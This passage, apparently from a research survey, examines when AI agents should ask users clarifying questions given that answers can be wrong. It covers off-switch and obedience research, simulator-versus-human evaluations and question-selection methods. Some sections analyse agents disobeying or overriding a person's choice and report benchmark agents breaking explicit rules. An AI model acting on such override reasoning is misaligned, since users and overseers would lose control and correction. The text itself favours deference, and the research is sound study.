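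At a correction rate of 57%, asking beats booking the hotel at once by only 0.09 points. If being asked also makes users 13 percentage points less likely to catch a mistake, as the study of clarifying questions suggests it might, booking at once is better by 0.02 points. An agent this close to the threshold can't be confident it has chosen correctly, but neither choice loses much. Mistakes that users can't see, such as booking the wrong hotel for a friend, are more dangerous.

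### Deferring to a fallible person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a closely related question, whether a machine should let a person overrule it. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly how much value, $U$, a possible action has for them. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. If the human always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, for the same reason that free information can't make a decision worse.

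This changes if the human can make mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 10. Acting at once is worth 8 points. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, proposing the action first is worth $9 - 10e$, so the robot should propose it only if $e$ is below 10%. The same kind of calculation gives the hotel agent's 30% limit for following the answer "sea".

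Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ the rate at which this probability rises with $U$. The advantage of proposing over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{overruled}),$$

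where the last term is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. That part of the formula is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first part is what it gains because the human's decisions depend on how good the action is. Deferring is therefore most valuable when the robot is unsure and the human is discerning. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

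The model assumes a single decision, no penalty for proposing, a robot that knows how error-prone the human is, and a human who is the robot's only source of further information. A robot that is overconfident about $U$ will defer too little. Making it less confident than the evidence warrants causes it to bother the human unnecessarily. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff.

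*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The person has fixed preferences and knows them, but sometimes gives the wrong order, mostly when the options are close in value. A robot that infers the preferences from all the orders so far can recognise some of these mistakes. If its model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes.

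A wrong model can cancel this advantage. In simulations, robots whose models left out features the person cared about obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than the always-obedient robot. A hotel agent that ignores the season would similarly treat every summer request for the sea as a slip. To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey the first ten orders while calculating what it would have done after seeing each order alone. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

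They also show that a robot inferring preferences by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, takes the same actions whatever error level it assumes. Changing the assumed error level rescales all the estimated preferences equally, so their ranking stays the same. Those actions can still be wrong. After one answer, a hotel agent using maximum likelihood would book whatever the user said, because the method ignores the 70% starting belief. If the user's error rate were 35%, that booking would get 6.5 points, while the centre is worth 7. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err towards obedience until their models improve. That policy is safer when the model is missing features than when users are often wrong.

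### Can a slightly wrong model lead to a very wrong goal?

Every model of a user is wrong to some extent, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in what the agent infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about systems that infer a person's goals from their behaviour by maximum likelihood.

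The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire a thruster. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the system's model predicts but whose true goal is very far from the goal the system infers. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions the system observed. Real biases are unlikely to fall on exactly those actions.

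The encouraging result rules out such abrupt changes. It assumes that the probability of each action is *strongly log-concave* in the goal parameters $\theta$, which means roughly that making an option more valuable never makes the person turn away from it. The expected error in the inferred goal is then at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right].$$

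Here $\theta^*$ is the true goal, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs from the model $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations $s$ they meet.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with several biases, and in a lunar-landing game with data from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity. As the model of these people's play became more accurate, so did the inferred goal. The theory assumes that enough behaviour would identify the goal uniquely. It also measures errors in the inferred goal rather than the harm caused by acting on them, and a small error could still be harmful in an unusual situation.

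The loss is similarly limited in the hotel example. As long as fewer than half of answers are wrong, misjudging the error rate by 5 percentage points loses at most 0.5 points. But this limit covers only small misjudgments. An agent that expects the misinformed wedding guest to be right 95% of the time, when the guest is wrong 95% of the time, is off by 90 percentage points. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly treating people as noisily rational harmed inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did when the system knew which type it faced. An agent may therefore gain more from knowing what kind of mistakes its users make than from having users who make fewer.

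### How often current models ask

Most language-model agents don't calculate the value of information, and recent tests suggest that they usually ask too little. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mix of clear and ambiguous questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when told to answer the questions, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it may be smaller than it looks, since many models also labelled a large share of the clear questions ambiguous.

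Newer agents ask more, but how much depends heavily on the set-up. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 tasks with vague or missing details. They used four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tools. On average, agents asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Agents seldom asked when the request left out a rule about what they were allowed to do. They finished 77.5% of those tasks, but broke a rule each time. An agent can't judge whether a question about a rule is worth asking if it has never considered that the rule might exist.

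In a separate test by Gulati and colleagues on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, which is too late for most questions about the goal.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from requests to three agents that search for sources and write long reports. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing the gaps, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that hadn't noticed a gap. This may be only because the agents noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill.

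Telling models to ask can make them ask too often. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask either did so about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

These tests mostly judge agents against users who would give correct answers, so they may exaggerate how much more an agent should ask real people. But users' mistakes don't justify all of the agents' failures to ask. In the tool-use tasks with unclear goals, success rose from 40% to 78% when the agent got the right information early. Even if every wrong answer led to failure, an early question would raise the success rate as long as fewer than about 49% of answers were wrong. For smaller details, the error rate has to be much lower. If an agent is already 90% sure of a preference, it gains nothing from the answer once one answer in ten is wrong.

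## Have these methods been tested on realistic users?

These methods have mostly not been tested on realistic users. In most tests of whether agents ask good questions, a language model called a *user simulator* plays the user. Researchers write down what the user wants, show it only to the simulator, and tell the simulator to answer the agent's questions from it. They then check what the agent did against the same written goal.

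This arrangement makes several assumptions of the standard model true by design. The user's goal exists before the conversation starts, and the simulated user knows it. The goal also stays in the simulator's prompt throughout, so a question can't change it. Some simulated users are less helpful. COPREF's shoppers can't state certain preferences until they get help, and REVOIR's inattentive user dismisses questions, but both still have a fixed goal that the researchers chose in advance.

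### How the right answer gets into the script

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in which an agent uses simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. The researchers started with complete requests, then removed a detail, made part of the request impossible, or added a condition that called for the user's approval. In one task, the user asks the agent to email their workout note to a friend, but the user has two such notes. The researchers store each missing detail as a question and answer. In this task, the stored answer is "the note about workout motivation". The user simulator checks whether the agent's question matches a stored one. If it does, the simulator gives the stored answer in its own words. If not, it tells the agent to work out the answer itself or ask something else.

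The researchers read 312 of the simulator's replies and judged whether a person with the same information would have answered similarly. They found four incorrect replies (1.3%) and took this as a sign that the simulator is reliable. It does follow its script reliably, but it is too accurate to be a realistic user. People answered 7.5% of questions wrongly in Battleship and 12–17% in product search. In the hotel example, an answer is worth 2.87 points at the simulator's error rate and 1.27 at the highest human rate.

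Some scripts include mistakes by the user. One user gives an email address that doesn't exist, and another asks to return their last 32 orders when they mean the last four. The agent can discover both mistakes by looking in the apps, and the user corrects them as soon as the agent points them out. The wedding guest who wrongly believes the party is in town is harder to help, because the agent can't discover that mistake by looking in a hotel booking system.

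AppWorld-UL's main score requires the agent to ask every necessary question but doesn't penalize extra ones. Chen and colleagues chose this because an extra question may be reasonable. As a result, the score can't show when an agent asks too many questions.

In *ASKTOACT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to ask for missing details before it uses software tools. They removed details from complete requests and kept those details as the correct answers. In the basic test, the user simulator has three scripted replies: it can refuse to answer several questions at once, say that it does not know, or give an answer copied from the full request. It says "I do not know" only when the full request doesn't contain the answer, which means the agent asked about something irrelevant. The basic test therefore never simulates a user who has forgotten a detail the agent needs.

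A harder version of the test gives the simulator one of six personalities. Some are irritable or reluctant to answer, and one, a joker, gives a false name but corrects it in the same message. The personalities change how politely and willingly the user answers, but not whether the final answer is right.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent simulator, which plays a person seeking legal advice. It receives the key facts of a real Chinese court case and expresses uncertainty about anything beyond them. In a pilot study, students read about a case for two minutes and then described it from memory. The eight students without legal training included 68.1% of the key details, and the eight law students included 86.6%. The simulated user's opening messages imitate these omissions, but the simulator can supply the missing facts when a model asks, which is harder for a client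 who has forgotten them.

### Simulators and people on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much user simulators differ from people. The same agent, running on GPT-5.2, served 451 people and 31 simulators across 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop.

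The comparison covered how users write, how much information they give at once, how they handle clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. The table compares people with GPT-4o as the simulator on two measures of writing style, one of clarification and one of reactions to problems.

| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
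| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

For each measure, the researchers calculated a similarity score from the simulator's rate $M$ and the human rate $H$:

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

A simulator scores 100 on a behaviour if it shows that behaviour as often as people do. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, so it scored 67 on that measure. The overall index averages the scores for the four kinds of behaviour with two others, for how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users matched its rates with people and how similarly the two groups rated the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When the researchers compared groups of people with each other in the same way, the groups scored 92.7.

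The clarification score combines five measures: how often users sound uncertain, sound certain, challenge the agent, ask what it means, and ask for information. GPT-4o hedged more than people did. UserLM-8b, a model trained specifically to imitate users, erred in the other direction, expressing uncertainty in only 3.0% of messages and certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. All five measures rely on matching words and phrases, so they capture how users sound but not whether they answer correctly, which matters more for the value of asking. A simulator that never gives a wrong answer could still get a perfect clarification score.

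The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues think simulators make the task too easy by volunteering details and cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. In one example, a person returning an air purifier typed just a name and a postcode and needed eight turns to finish, while the simulator explained itself in full sentences and finished in three. The agent succeeded less often with the four models trained to imitate users than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' poor role-playing.

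The human results may themselves be too favourable to the agent. The researchers kept only conversations that passed an automatic judge, which checked, among other things, that participants had not invented facts such as a user ID. This screening may have removed some of the wrong answers that real users give. On the other hand, some participants may have struggled because they were pursuing someone else's goal, which would make the agent look worse than it is.

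Telling a simulator to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Which simulator, and which people?

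The choice of simulator can also change an agent's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks and tried four models as the user. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 percentage points. AppWorld-UL's tighter script seems to reduce this effect, since success rates with three different simulators ranged from 39.2% to 44.5%.

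Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, ranging from ones where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to ones where it had always succeeded. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with the simulator and 45.2% with American participants, but the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points across the levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed probably comes from selection, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may do better on the next five runs even with the same simulator.

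The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with white American speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). This gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% against 52.1%), although only 22 Black participants were in that age group. The simulated results were also further from the real ones for Black participants, with an average gap of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for white participants. Differences between the four countries were not significant.

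The study can't separate users' mistakes from the agent's failures to understand them, but either could make answers less useful. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups of hotel users, and 10% of answers from the first group and 25% from the second point to the wrong hotel. An agent that assumes the average rate of 17.5% asks everyone, gaining 1 point per user in the first group and losing 0.5 in the second.

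Participants in both studies played assigned roles. The researchers told them what to buy, return or change, and in the study by Zhou and colleagues the instructions stayed on screen beside the chat. These people could misread a question or lose patience, but they didn't have to work out what they wanted. So even the tests with people covered only users who had a fixed goal and knew it.

### People with goals of their own

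Records of ordinary use don't have this problem. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts. A language model read each session and sorted the user into one of four types:

- *Expert nitpickers* keep a stable goal and correct the agent's work in detail.
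- *Vague requesters* leave out details and let the agent decide.
- *Mind changers* redirect the work partway through.
- The last type covers everyone else.

Expert nitpickers, the most common type, know what they want, as the standard model assumes. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code and 8.0% of other sessions, or about 7% overall. If hotel users changed their preference at that rate after answering, and 10% of answers were wrong, an answer would still be worth about 1.7 points, so the agent should ask. But hotel users may change their minds more often, because a traveller may book months ahead, while a coding session may last only an hour. The label also misses changes of mind that don't show in the conversation.

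Users who make vague requests are harder to interpret, because someone who leaves a choice to the agent may not care about it, may not know enough to choose, or may want to see a first attempt before deciding. A question would do little for the first user, but an explanation might help the second and an example might help the third. The simulators in AppWorld-UL and AskToAct don't represent these differences, because they can answer every relevant question.

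Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it or objected to its work after 50.2% of prompts. Many of these objections had nothing to do with unclear requests, so these figures don't show that the agent should have asked far more often.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, the request had left out something important, so a question could plausibly have prevented the misunderstanding. For example, one agent built a page that scrolled endlessly when the developer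 wanted numbered pages. In 38% of all episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, sometimes one to stop asking for confirmation.

The developers in these records chose to share their sessions, so they may be more experienced with agents than most people. Misunderstandings that a developer silently fixed or never noticed don't appear among the objections. Nobody wrote down the developers' true intents in advance, so researchers can't check an answer against them as they can in a simulation. But at one question in about 30 turns, SWE-chat should contain thousands of answers to agents' questions, and researchers could learn something about error rates by counting how often users later contradicted those answers.

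### What an agent learns from a user who is always right

Researchers use simulators to train agents as well as to test them. About 92% of the requests in the AskToAct dataset have something missing. In its training conversations, the user's tone ranges from friendly to irritated, but the user supplies the correct detail whenever the agent asks a proper question. When the agent asks a vague or irrelevant question, the user says they don't know, and the agent apologises, asks a better question and gets the answer. An agent trained this way could easily learn to ask again whenever a user says "I don't know". If the user really doesn't know, perhaps because they never asked which hotel their friend prefers, each new attempt would waste another point of effort.

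This kind of training also makes an agent trust answers too much. If answers are always right, the hotel agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If a share $e$ of answers is wrong, it should ask only when its confidence is below $0.9 - e$. At the 17.3% error rate from product search, that limit is about 73%. An agent that is 80% sure would then score 8 by booking, but if it was trained on perfect users, it would ask first and score 7.27. It would also have no reason to check a surprising answer.

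Simulators can also teach an agent to ask too little. UserLM-8b gave 4.8 details, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. If simulated users volunteer most of what the agent needs, the agent gets little practice at getting that information from people who type only a few words at a time. How strongly either habit carries over to real users depends on what else the agent learned in training, so we can't tell from these figures alone which habit will be stronger.

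Some conclusions from simulated tests hold even if users are far from perfect. On AppWorld-UL's tasks with an ambiguous detail, an agent using GPT-5.5 asked only 51% of the necessary questions. It succeeded 83.3% of the time when it received the missing details at the start, and 24.5% when the simulator refused to reveal them. Even if every wrong answer led to failure, getting answers would raise the success rate as long as fewer than about 70% of them were wrong. The result shows that the agent misses gaps it should notice, but not how often a question is worth asking in everyday use, because the tasks were designed so that the missing detail would matter.

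Comparisons between methods are less reliable. If two methods are tested on the same simulator, some of its flaws will affect both equally, but a simulator that answers perfectly favours whichever method asks more questions. A method that wins by asking more might therefore lose its lead with real people. This is less of a concern for REVOIR's results, because its answers were nearly as good as those of competing methods and it asked fewer questions.

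### Why researchers still use simulators

Studies with people are slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 human conversations, three for each of their 165 tasks, all with one agent. They also ran 31 simulators three times on each task, which produced more than 15,000 conversations. A value-of-information method has to be tested at several question costs, with several models and against several competing methods, and few research groups could afford to do all of that with people.

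Simulators also allow a fair comparison, because two agents can face a user with exactly the same goal and knowledge. A real person would remember the first conversation during the second. Chen and colleagues add that a tightly scripted user makes failures easier to explain. If a simulator improvises, researchers may not be able to tell whether the agent asked badly or the simulator answered badly.

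The same control would help researchers study unreliable users. Because they know the simulated user's true intent, they can make exactly 20% of answers wrong, make the same mistake recur when the agent asks again, or change the goal halfway through, and then measure how much each failure harms the agent. With real people, they often can't tell which answers were wrong. The weakness of most current benchmarks is that they use this control to remove mistakes instead of adding realistic ones.

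Real conversations can help make the added mistakes realistic. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns SWE-chat sessions into repeatable coding tasks, each with a simulated user based on the original session. This can preserve a developer's vague requests and changes of direction. But a transcript contains no answer to a question the original agent never asked, so the simulator still has to invent one.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same. To test when an agent should ask, at least some of those people would need to bring their own goals, such as a trip they intend to take. Researchers could then find out whether they liked the hotel the agent booked.

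## How can the decision rule allow for fallible users?

The value-of-information formula still works when users make mistakes, as long as the response model includes the right error rate. Most remedies therefore improve the response model or the question without changing the formula. Others make a wrong action easier to undo, or limit what the agent may count as a gain.

### Estimating how reliable a user is

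To estimate a user's error rate, an agent needs some answers that it can check. It can count how often the user cancels a booking that matched their answer, or compare what they say about a past trip with the receipt. A few answers are weak evidence, so the agent should start from the usual error rate for that kind of question and adjust it as it checks more of the user's answers.

For example, the agent could start from the 17.3% error rate in product search and count it as ten earlier answers, 1.73 of them wrong. If the agent then checks five of this user's answers and finds them all correct, the estimate becomes 1.73/15, or 11.5%, and the net value of the hotel question rises from 0.27 to 0.85. If one of the five was wrong, the estimate is 18.2% and the question is still barely worth asking. An agent that relied on the user's record alone would estimate a 100% error rate if the first answer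 it checked was wrong.

The starting estimate of a user's reliability can determine whether an agent ever asks a question. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a method for judging the sources an agent can consult, starts every source at a reliability of one half and adjusts that figure as it verifies outcomes. A hotel agent that started its users at one half would assign no value to their answers, so it would never ask a question or revise its estimate.

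Estimating the noise in users' answers separately for each kind of question also helps. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends fitting the noise level to real data for each type of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons. In its simulations and user study, overestimating people's rationality seriously harmed learning. Fitting the noise level improved learning even when people had systematic biases that the model left out.

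A reliability score can also lead the agent to ignore people. Once the estimated error rate passes 30%, an agent using the formula will book the centre whatever the user says. Some of those "errors" may be the agent's own misunderstandings, which would be a particular problem for speakers of dialects it handles badly. It is safer if a low score makes the agent check what the user said but never override it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies this for household agents that receive possibly false corrections. The agent can look for evidence in its surroundings or question the speaker before it accepts the correction. This works for facts, such as which cupboard holds a mug, but a hotel agent can't look up what the user would enjoy, so the user should make the final decision.

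### When the error rate itself is uncertain

Suppose the agent knows only that a user's error rate is either 5% or 35%, with equal probability. It can score each plan under both response models and average the scores, weighting each by its model's probability.

| Plan | Score if 5% of answers are wrong | Score if 35% are wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the centre at once | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ask and follow the answer | 8.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
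| Find out the error rate, then choose | 8.5 | 7 | 7.75 |

The average error rate is 20%, so asking just breaks even. But finding out which kind of user this is would be worth 0.75 points, so easily obtained evidence about reliability is valuable. Even one old answer helps if the agent can check it. There is an 80% chance that the answer was correct, in which case the expected error rate falls to 17.2% and asking has a net value of 0.28 points. If it was wrong, the expected rate rises to 31% and the agent should book the centre. The check is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.22 points, before any deduction for making it.

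The agent shouldn't replace the two models with a fixed error rate of 20%, because a user who got the first answer wrong is more likely to get the second one wrong too. The two methods agree after one answer, but after two independent answers of "sea", the fixed rate gives the sea a probability of 87%, while averaging over the two kinds of user gives 82%.

Averaging requires probabilities for the models, and the agent may have no good basis for them. A *worst-case rule* doesn't need them. Under this rule, the agent chooses the plan whose lowest possible score is highest. Here it books the centre, because 7 is better than 5.5. The rule makes the agent very cautious about relying on users. If the right hotel were worth 1,000 points, the agent would still book the centre, giving up 249 points with a reliable user to avoid losing 51 with an unreliable one. It would make the same choice even if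 unreliable users were extremely rare.

Another option is to minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between a plan's score and the best score possible with that user. At 1,000 points, the agent asks under this rule, because asking has a largest regret of 51 and the other plan has one of 249. At the usual 10 points, both plans have a largest regret of 1.5, so this rule favours neither plan, and nor does the average. Both rules also depend on which response models the designer includes. If the designer adds a user who nearly always answers wrongly, the worst-case rule will never select the plan of asking and then following the answer.

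### Choosing questions when mistakes persist

If the user will repeat a mistake, the agent needs to ask a different question. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) presents EC², an algorithm for choosing questions when each one has a fixed answer that may be wrong.

1. List every possible intent together with every pattern of mistakes the user might make. Each combination predicts a full set of answers.
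2. Group the combinations by the action that their answers would support.
3. Link every pair of combinations from different groups, and give each link a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
4. Ask the question that should remove the most weight per unit of cost. An answer removes a link when it rules out the combination at either end.
5. Stop when all the remaining combinations support the same action.

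The expected cost of the questions is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times that of the best possible strategy, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely combination. Golovin and colleagues also show that choosing questions by their immediate value of information can lead to a far higher cost.

The hotel example shows why. Suppose the agent can ask about the location, swimming before breakfast and walking to restaurants, and each answer points to one of the two hotels. Exactly one of the three answers is wrong, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and repeating a question never corrects it. A single answer is wrong one third of the time and doesn't help on its own, so an agent that looks only one question ahead books the centre for 7 points. An agent that keeps asking until two answers agree always books the right hotel. It needs 2.67 questions on average, so it scores 7.33.

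Golovin and colleagues tested several methods of choosing questions to find which of four economic theories described a person's choices between gambles. With simulated people who made random errors, choosing questions by immediate value of information did worse than choosing at random. A faster version of EC² did best when the details of each theory were known in advance. When those details were uncertain, it did no better than choosing the question expected to reveal the most information.

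EC² has two limitations for an agent. The number of possible error patterns grows very quickly with the number of questions, and the algorithm finds a low-effort way to reach a decision without considering whether the decision is worth that effort. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) extends the approach to cases where some doubt would remain after every question.

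Asking different questions helps only if the errors in the answers have different causes. The wedding guest who wrongly thinks the party is in town will answer all three hotel questions based on that belief. The agent would learn more by asking, "What address is on the invitation?"

Tests with simulated users may not show whether an agent can allow for fallible users. The simulated user in *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) can give partial, outdated or conflicting information in its first reply, which is more realistic than a perfect user. But the simulated user also labels doubtful claims as unverified or conflicting and corrects them in later turns, so an agent can succeed just by asking again.

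### Asking questions people can answer easily

Some errors come from questions that are too hard. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to move. If it splits the range of speeds in half, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could answer reliably. They show that a popular method, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses, can rate a choice between two identical options as the best possible question.

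They choose questions by *information gain* instead:

$$I = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,[H(y \mid \theta)].$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer $y$, and the second is how unsure a user with intent $\theta$ would be when answering. If every user would be equally likely to say yes or no, both terms are one bit and the question provides no information. If half of users would certainly say yes and the other half would certainly say no, the second term is zero and the question provides one bit.

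Bıyık and colleagues also let users answer "About Equal", and their robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. If they don't know how noisy a user's choices are, they average the information gain over the possible noise levels. In tests with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot, users found these questions easier. In both simulations, users also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from these questions.

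The method works only if the response model correctly predicts which questions people find hard. *DAPPER* (2025) later measured this more directly. People couldn't tell apart about 60% of the most similar pairs of robot behaviours. When they did express a preference, they chose correctly more than 80% of the time, and 100% of the time when the pairs were different enough. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that very different options are also hard to compare. A user may struggle to choose between a cheap room in the centre and an expensive villa by the sea, because both price and location differ. An agent could make the choice easier by showing two hotels at the same price.

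Language models can also screen questions. *MAPLE* (2024) ranks questions by how informative they are, then uses a language model to estimate which of the top-ranked ones the person can answer. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to start with broad questions, such as a film's genre, before asking about details such as directors. Broad questions are probably easier to answer, but a wrong answer to one can make all the later questions irrelevant.

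Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, compared questions that users could answer about software bugs with questions they couldn't. The answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message, while the unanswerable ones were about the program's internal workings. The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, with rewards for asking relevant, answerable questions. A coding agent resolved 22.4% of incomplete bug reports without asking anything, 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% when CLARITI asked an average of 3.0.

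The agent's success rate fell to 24.4% without the reward for answerability. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small to explain the whole drop in success. The simulated user also answered from the complete bug report, so it never guessed when it didn't know.

Information gain doesn't measure whether an answer would change the booking. A hotel agent should therefore estimate the user's error rate from how easy the question is to answer, then calculate the value of information as usual.

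### Examples, drafts and visible controls

Users who haven't formed a preference need something to react to. COPREF's user study suggested that examples and explanations can help them. An agent can also show a draft or let the user adjust the result directly.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tested the last of these with *DimSteer*, a writing tool that replaces some written instructions with sliders. The system generates 30 versions of a text and finds up to three main ways the model's internal activity varies between them. A second language model names these, for example "formality" or "urgency", and the user adjusts each with a slider. The tool can highlight what changed and reset the sliders.

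Sixteen people revised five texts with sliders and the same five with written instructions. They took an average of 3.2 minutes per text with sliders and 5.7 minutes with written instructions. They rated the work as much less demanding with sliders, but felt equally successful with both. All 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, although 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes.

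Mallavarapu and Gu interpret this as people recognising preferences they couldn't put into words. But the sliders may have suggested those preferences. The study didn't test whether people would want the same changes if they had seen different sliders first. Participants were evenly split on which interface they would use for their own writing, and some missed being able to explain exactly what they wanted.

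An agent may not need access to a model's internal activity to offer useful controls. In a small follow-up, eight people judged 84% of the controls proposed by an ordinary language model to be useful, compared with 81% of DimSteer's. More of DimSteer's controls were both useful and ones people hadn't anticipated (29% against 17%). The test compared only the controls' names, so it doesn't show which controls would work better.

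Any example can act as an anchor. An agent can reduce this risk by showing at least two contrasting examples, varying their order and letting the user reject them all. But more examples take longer to read. In the earlier hotel example, the pictures stop being worthwhile once the effort of looking at them exceeds 2.1 points.

### Adapting to different kinds of user

In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can turn a vague request into a detailed software plan. Their benchmark has 341 tasks: 140 games, 100 small apps and 101 websites. Each task starts with a request of about a sentence, while the full plan averages 193 separate requirements. The model can ask questions for up to 20 rounds before it writes its own version of the plan.

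A simulated user answers questions from the full plan while acting as an expert nitpicker, a vague requester or a mind changer, the three main user types in SWE-chat. The resulting plan scores 1 for each requirement it covers, 0 for each it omits and −1 for each it contradicts, averaged over all requirements. The table shows average scores for six models and how long one of them, GPT-5.6-Sol, usually kept asking.

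| User type | Questions that clarified a requirement | Average plan score | Rounds used by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert nitpicker | 45% | 0.61 | 2–3 |
| Vague requester | 18% | 0.43 | 14–15 |
| Mind changer | 21% | 0.44 | About 6 |

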